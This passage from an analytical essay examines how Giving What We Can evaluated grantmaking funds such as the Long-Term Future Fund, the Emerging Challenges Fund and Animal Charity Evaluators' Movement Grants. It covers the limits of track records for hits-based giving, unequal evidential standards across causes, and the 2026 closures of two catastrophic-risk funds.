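Donors have to decide before the results are known. By the time they are, a fund may have different managers and applicants, so its past success may be a poor guide to how well it will use new donations. Reviewing a fund's process at least lets evaluators examine its current people and methods, and judge decisions by how sensible they were rather than by how they turned out.

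The rarity of hits is another reason to look at process. In an invented example, Fund A and Fund B each make 100 grants. Each grant has a 2% chance of being a hit at Fund A and a 4% chance at Fund B. If the grants succeed independently and all hits are equally valuable, Fund B is twice as good, averaging four hits to Fund A's two.

A donor may not be able to tell this from their records. Fund A will have four or more hits about 14% of the time, and Fund B will have two or fewer about 23% of the time. Fund A will have at least as many hits as Fund B about 27% of the time. With only 23 grants each, the number that Sempere rated, Fund A would have no hits 63% of the time and Fund B 39%.

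With 1,000 grants each, the chance that Fund A would equal or beat Fund B falls below 1%. At 250 grants a year, the LTFF would need four years to make that many, and longer to learn how they turned out. The ECF made too few grants to ever reach that number. Real records are also harder to interpret than this example, because hits differ greatly in size and people may not agree on what counts as a hit.

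But the example is a weaker argument against studying ordinary results, such as whether recipients complete the work they promised. If 50% of Fund A's recipients did so, compared with 70% of Fund B's, Fund A would match Fund B's total after 100 grants each well under 1% of the time. A fairly short record can therefore show whether a fund's recipients usually deliver, even if it reveals little about hits. The LTFF could have collected this information about its own grants, which would have helped to show whether the video game was an unlucky exception. A high completion rate would not prove that the work was valuable, and a fund that aimed for one might avoid the risky projects it was set up to support.

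The example shows that the record is a poor guide, but not that process is a better one. A grantmaker may choose badly and still write a full and balanced file, or have excellent judgement and write very little down. Once a recommendation depends on the files, grantmakers have a reason to improve the paperwork whether or not this improves their choices. A reviewer without expertise in the field may also be unable to test the premises of the case for a grant, as GWWC found with the ECF's technical grant.

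Process review can predict impact only if the files contain the reasons that actually decided each grant, the reviewer can tell good reasons from bad ones, and the grants chosen through a better process do more good than those rejected. In a hits-based portfolio, where a few very large successes produce most of the good, a better process must be more likely to fund those successes. A fund that reliably rejects weak projects but also rejects the strangest and best ones would do well in a process review and could still do less good overall.

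Science funders could test part of this by comparing reviewers' scores for research proposals with the publications and citations that follow. A strong relationship would be encouraging, but it would apply only loosely to these two funds, because citations accumulate within a few years and are easy to count, while a reduction in catastrophic risk may never be visible. The test would also measure how well reviewers rank proposals, whereas GWWC had to judge how well whole organisations choose grants.

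A more direct test would compare the LTFF's own scores for funded projects with the projects' later results, rated by someone who had not seen the scores. The fund approved only applications above a threshold, so the range of scores would be narrow, and an evaluator would also want to follow applicants who had just missed the threshold. Some of them would have found money elsewhere, though perhaps not many. Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, told donors in the session by Linch and colleagues that only around 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes.

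## How the conclusions held up from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 GWWC decided not to recommend a global health fund because of errors in its cost-effectiveness estimates, while the LTFF and the ECF kept recommendations that were not based on such estimates. Readers asked whether a recommendation meant the same thing in every cause. GWWC replied that repeated evaluation would push every evaluator to improve. But it never re-examined the LTFF or the ECF, and in 2026 the managers of both funds decided to close them.

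### Unequal standards

The rejected fund was Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund, which aims to make grants at least ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers through the charity GiveDirectly. Giving What We Can found mistakes and poorly justified guesses in some of the fund's quick calculations, and thought that correcting them could bring the estimates below ten times. It was also concerned that the senior researcher who ran the fund had recently left, and that colleagues did too little to check the work. Giving What We Can thought the fund might be as good as GiveWell, but hadn't seen enough evidence to justify saying so.

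Founders Pledge's research director called the evaluation thorough but doubted that anyone except GiveWell could pass such a test in global health. Founders Pledge's fund often gave urgent grants of $50,000 to $200,000 to young organisations. It would have had less time to find others if it had studied each one as closely as GiveWell does, so it accepted some mistakes. The LTFF's managers defended their own light analysis in much the same way.

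A commenter gave a hypothetical example of why the mistakes might still matter. Two funders each choose 16 of 100 projects, all of which do about 10 units of good. One funder measures this exactly, while the other makes random errors with a standard deviation of 3 units and picks the projects with the highest estimates. The second funder's choices will each seem to do about 13 units or more, although they are no better than the rest. The research director agreed that uncertainty inflates the estimates of funded grants.

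The same thing can happen to a grantmaker who uses no estimates, because managers who fund whatever impresses them most will tend to pick projects they have overrated. GWWC could find Founders Pledge's errors because the fund had written down its calculations. GWWC's failure to find similar errors at the LTFF and the ECF is therefore not evidence that those funds judged better.

GWWC's rules also made the test harder in global health. Whitfield (2024) explained in *Evaluating Evaluators 2024* that if GWWC already relied on an evaluator, it would compare any newcomer with that one. If it relied on none, an evaluator only had to offer options plausibly among the best for its worldview. Founders Pledge therefore had to match GiveWell, while the LTFF and the ECF had no established competitor to match because they were the first two funds GWWC examined in their cause.

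One reader of the reports objected that donors could not easily see this difference. The reader had assumed, partly because of how GWWC presented its recommendations, that the LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell. GWWC usually promoted the funds together and said little about the difference, except that catastrophic risks were harder to make progress on and needed specialised grantmakers. The reader worried that looser standards could expose donors to more waste, or even fraud.

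Michael Townsend, who had written the reports on the LTFF and the ECF but no longer worked at GWWC, replied, speaking for himself. He said GWWC wanted to help donors have the most impact they could expect given their worldview, which might not mean giving to the most thoroughly vetted fund. Someone who took the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously, he said, would probably still prefer the LTFF or the ECF, even if GWWC had less evidence about them than about GiveWell.

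This is a good defence of recommending the funds, but it doesn't answer the complaint about how GWWC presented them. A donor can reasonably accept weak evidence in exchange for a chance of doing much more good, but only if they know the evidence is weak. Another commenter said that hits-based giving doesn't excuse a fund from estimating its impact. Such a fund still needs to consider how likely a hit is, how much good it would do, what early signs to look for and what the next grant would add.

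The original reader suggested replacing a simple yes or no with a small label for riskier options or a rating of how strong the evidence was. Townsend saw no easy fix and feared that warning labels could make the funds look worse than they were. A "high risk" label could do that, but a label that describes the review, for example by stating whether GWWC had checked any results, is less likely to. Giving What We Can's *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity*, a page for donors, mentions that impact is harder to measure in this field. It also says that GWWC's researchers have "vetted the best giving options in this area", although they had completed evaluations of only two funds there.

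Another reader worried that evaluation would become steadily more rigorous in global health and animal welfare but not in work on the long-term future. GWWC replied that its evaluations put pressure on evaluators in every cause, because it told them where they could improve and compared several within a cause. An evaluator that did not improve while another did would be more likely to lose its recommendation.

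### Movement Grants, rejected and then recommended

The best example of this pressure is Movement Grants, through which Animal Charity Evaluators supports smaller animal advocacy groups. In 2023 GWWC thought the programme gave too much weight to working in neglected countries and spread its money over too many projects without fully funding the best. The programme also capped grants at $50,000 each and $150,000 over an organisation's lifetime.

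A year later Whitfield found that the programme had removed both caps and changed how it chose grants.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 200 | 324 |
| Share of applications funded | about 25% | 10% |
| Share of funded applications that received the full amount | about 10% | 74% |
| Total granted | $800,000 | $1.1 million |
| Share of money for sub-Saharan Africa | 33% | 8% |

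Animal Charity Evaluators, which had failed the 2023 evaluation, changed its grantmaking and said that it had made several of its changes after reflecting on that evaluation. GWWC recommended the evaluator's Movement Grants programme within a year and gave it half of GWWC's own animal welfare fund.

GWWC also saw far more of this programme's work than of Longview's. It had records for 287 of the 324 applications, including most of the rejected ones, but had seen only one grant that Longview considered thoroughly and then declined. It could therefore compare applications that had narrowly succeeded with some that had narrowly failed. Very rough estimates for five borderline cases mostly fell within a factor of ten of one another, which suggested that the programme wasn't badly misjudging the scale of its projects. Whitfield admitted that the first estimates might have influenced the later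 ones.

But the evidence is about how the programme chose grants, and GWWC did not measure whether the 2024 grants helped more animals than the 2023 ones. GWWC also compared the programme with the Animal Welfare Fund as it was in 2023, so it could have missed any later change in that fund.

The review found that the programme's scoring system was poor but had done little harm. The programme scored each application for potential impact, based on the type of work, the country and the animals involved. Podcasts in Egypt and books in Moldova scored higher than any work for farmed animals in 119 of the 148 countries covered. Whitfield thought the score added more noise than information. However, funded applicants averaged 48.7 and unfunded ones 46.1, so the score had hardly affected the decisions, and a review of the scoring system alone would have judged the programme too harshly.

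Some of the improvements GWWC asked for would also make little difference to the grants. GWWC wanted a short summary of the reasons for each decision. Animal Charity Evaluators agreed to write these summaries, but said its record-keeping had no bearing on which grants it made. The summaries will make the next evaluation easier, but they won't be evidence of better choices.

The organisation's separate charity recommendation programme failed GWWC's evaluation for a second time. The organisation suggested in its reply that its detailed public reviews might have counted against it, because GWWC seemed to judge what it had published more than the quality of its internal decisions. If so, an evaluator that published less could have given GWWC less to criticise.

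### Two recommendations that GWWC never renewed

In 2024, GWWC did not evaluate any groups working on catastrophic risks, so it continued to recommend the LTFF and the ECF. In the same round, it stopped recommending a programme run by The Humane League, an animal charity, mainly because the evidence from 2023 was out of date. GWWC explained that it expected an evaluator's or grantmaker's approach to change more slowly than a single charity's work, so it could leave a verdict on a fund in place for longer.

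In 2025 GWWC doubled the average time it spent on each evaluation, to about 20 researcher-days, but it evaluated only two organisations, both in global health. One was GiveWell, which had made progress on all three weaknesses identified in GWWC's 2023 evaluation, including how it reviewed its forecasts, and kept its recommendation. This further supports the claim that repeat evaluation leads to improvement. It also supports the fear that rigour would grow only in some causes, because GWWC re-evaluated the evaluator with the most measurable results before it re-evaluated either of the catastrophic risk funds.

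When Giving What We Can announced the 2025 results, it named the ECF, the LTFF and the Animal Welfare Fund among its next priorities because it had last evaluated all three in 2023. The pressure it had described depends on evaluators expecting another review, but the managers of the ECF and the LTFF decided to close the funds before Giving What We Can re-evaluated either.

Donations continued to follow the 2023 verdicts. The grants recorded in Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* from early 2024 to July 2026 total a little over $2 million, split equally between the two funds. Besides any direct donations, each fund therefore received about $1 million based on a review that took about ten researcher-days.

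This money was a small part of the LTFF's income but equaled about 30% of everything the ECF had granted since 2022. GWWC had left itself free to change the split in such a case, but kept the shares equal throughout.

### Why the LTFF closed

EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026 and opened the Transformative AI Fund, which supports early-stage projects on the risks and other effects of very powerful AI. According to EA Funds, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. EA Funds called the LTFF highly impactful, but these figures don't measure what the grants achieved.

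Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, gave his own reasons for the decision in EA Funds' closing announcement. He and the other managers thought their other work was more valuable than grantmaking. Oliver Habryka, for example, had recently started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders give money to AI safety projects. Other funders had also set up large programmes for AI safety research, policy and career changes, so the LTFF was no longer one of very few places to apply.

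The growth in other funders also weakened GWWC's case for the LTFF, which rested partly on GWWC not knowing of a clearly better option. Even if the LTFF hadn't changed, a better option could have appeared, and GWWC could have found out only by evaluating more funds.

Parikh also described legal and reputational limits. EA Funds is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some of the grants that most excited Parikh, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to policy, created risks for the Centre and took a lot of time. Over time, Parikh began to consider only what the Centre could comfortably handle. A reviewer would struggle to see this effect in the fund's files, which record only the grants that managers considered. Parikh thought the limits were reasonable but did not want to work within them, and EA Funds is trying to reduce them for the new fund.

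Parikh decided against passing the LTFF's name to a new team because the fund's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". A new team using that name would have inherited a reputation, good or bad, that it had not earned.

Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* explains that the 2023 evaluation does not carry over to the Transformative AI Fund, because the managers are new and the remit is slightly different. This caution is sensible. It also suggests that much of what GWWC endorsed in 2023 was the judgement of particular people, which GWWC could see only indirectly in the files.

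The same reasoning limits how long any such verdict can last. GWWC treated a completely new team as a reason to start again, and counted one researcher's departure against the Founders Pledge fund. Most funds' teams change more gradually. If GWWC re-evaluates a fund only every few years, its recommendation can still stand after many of the people whose judgement it was based on have left.

The two teams also disagree about the value of full-time staff. Parikh thought they were useful for handling many small grants but rarely developed deep knowledge, because they spent too little time running organisations or doing research. The LTFF had therefore relied on part-time managers. The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. EA Funds believes that a similar change to full-time leadership was the main reason for the Animal Welfare Fund's recent success. It has also promised quick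 answers and quarterly reports on what it funds and why.

The new arrangement will probably do better in a process review, since GWWC's main complaints about the LTFF were slow replies and thin records. But if Parikh is right about where good judgement comes from, the new fund could run more smoothly and still choose worse projects. Only the results of the grants could settle this disagreement.

About $2.8 million of the LTFF's remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other long-term projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the old managers were to take part in the decisions. About $0.9 million was to go to the Transformative AI Fund. GWWC considers this transfer a positive signal, because the managers could have granted the money themselves. The signal is weak, though, because the new fund belongs to the same organisation and Parikh advises it. Lightcone Commons waived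 its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid an apparent conflict of interest. One commenter replied that the more important conflict was that the decision-makers would probably know many of the grantees.

### Why Longview is closing the ECF

Longview Philanthropy explained that running a public fund that covers several causes takes sustained time and attention, and that it thinks it is better suited to advising major donors. It planned one last round of grants and a final report for late 2026.

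Longview did not mention any dissatisfaction with the ECF's grants, so the closure is not evidence that GWWC misjudged them. But GWWC had asked in 2023 whether each evaluator had enough staff time for its methods, and the ECF had seemed the stronger of the two funds on staffing. Longview had the staff but decided they could do more good elsewhere, which a reviewer would be unlikely to learn from grant files.

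Longview pointed its donors to GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund but noted that it had not evaluated the fund in depth. Donors who followed this advice gave to a fund that would soon have no evaluated grantmaker to pass their money to.

### The search for replacements

Giving What We Can (GWWC) had hoped to complete several evaluations in catastrophic risks in 2026. It approached eight possible evaluators but reports that only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was available and ready. GWWC aimed to have results by December. *Best Charities*, its list of recommendations, includes no outside fund for catastrophic risks, compared with six options in global health and two in animal welfare.

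The nuclear fund pays for policy research, unofficial talks between rival powers and the training of experts. Carl Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel, who run it, also helped manage the ECF, so GWWC's earlier look at Longview's methods may be of some use. However, Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* explains that the fund would once have qualified for a recommendation because Longview managed it, but GWWC now requires an evaluation of the fund itself.

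Some evidence suggests that work in this field is short of money. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, a funders' group that Longview helped found had more than $68 million in promising proposals in its first round and awarded $5.4 million. But the nuclear fund covers AI only where it affects nuclear weapons, so it could not replace most of what the LTFF and the ECF supported.

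For this reason, GWWC does not expect to give it all of the money the Risks and Resilience Fund receives in the last quarter of 2026. Donations that arrived before October were still to go to the final rounds of the LTFF and the ECF. GWWC will hold the rest until it completes a wider set of evaluations in early 2027, and it expects to return to quarterly grants from the second quarter. If no evaluator passes, GWWC will probably choose grants itself, with expert advice, until it finds one it can rely on.

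Waiting protects donors from a poorly informed choice but delays grants. The Transformative AI Fund's founders expect people enriched by AI to donate large sums, and argue that small grants are needed now so that enough organisations will exist to use that money well. Donors who accept this argument can give directly to three funds that GWWC lists as promising but has not evaluated: the nuclear fund, the Transformative AI Fund and Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund.

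EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when GWWC expects it to have a record to examine. The fund opened in August 2026, so its oldest grants will be only a few months old by then, and it supports projects at their earliest stage. GWWC will be able to see which projects the new team chose and why, but not yet whether many succeeded.
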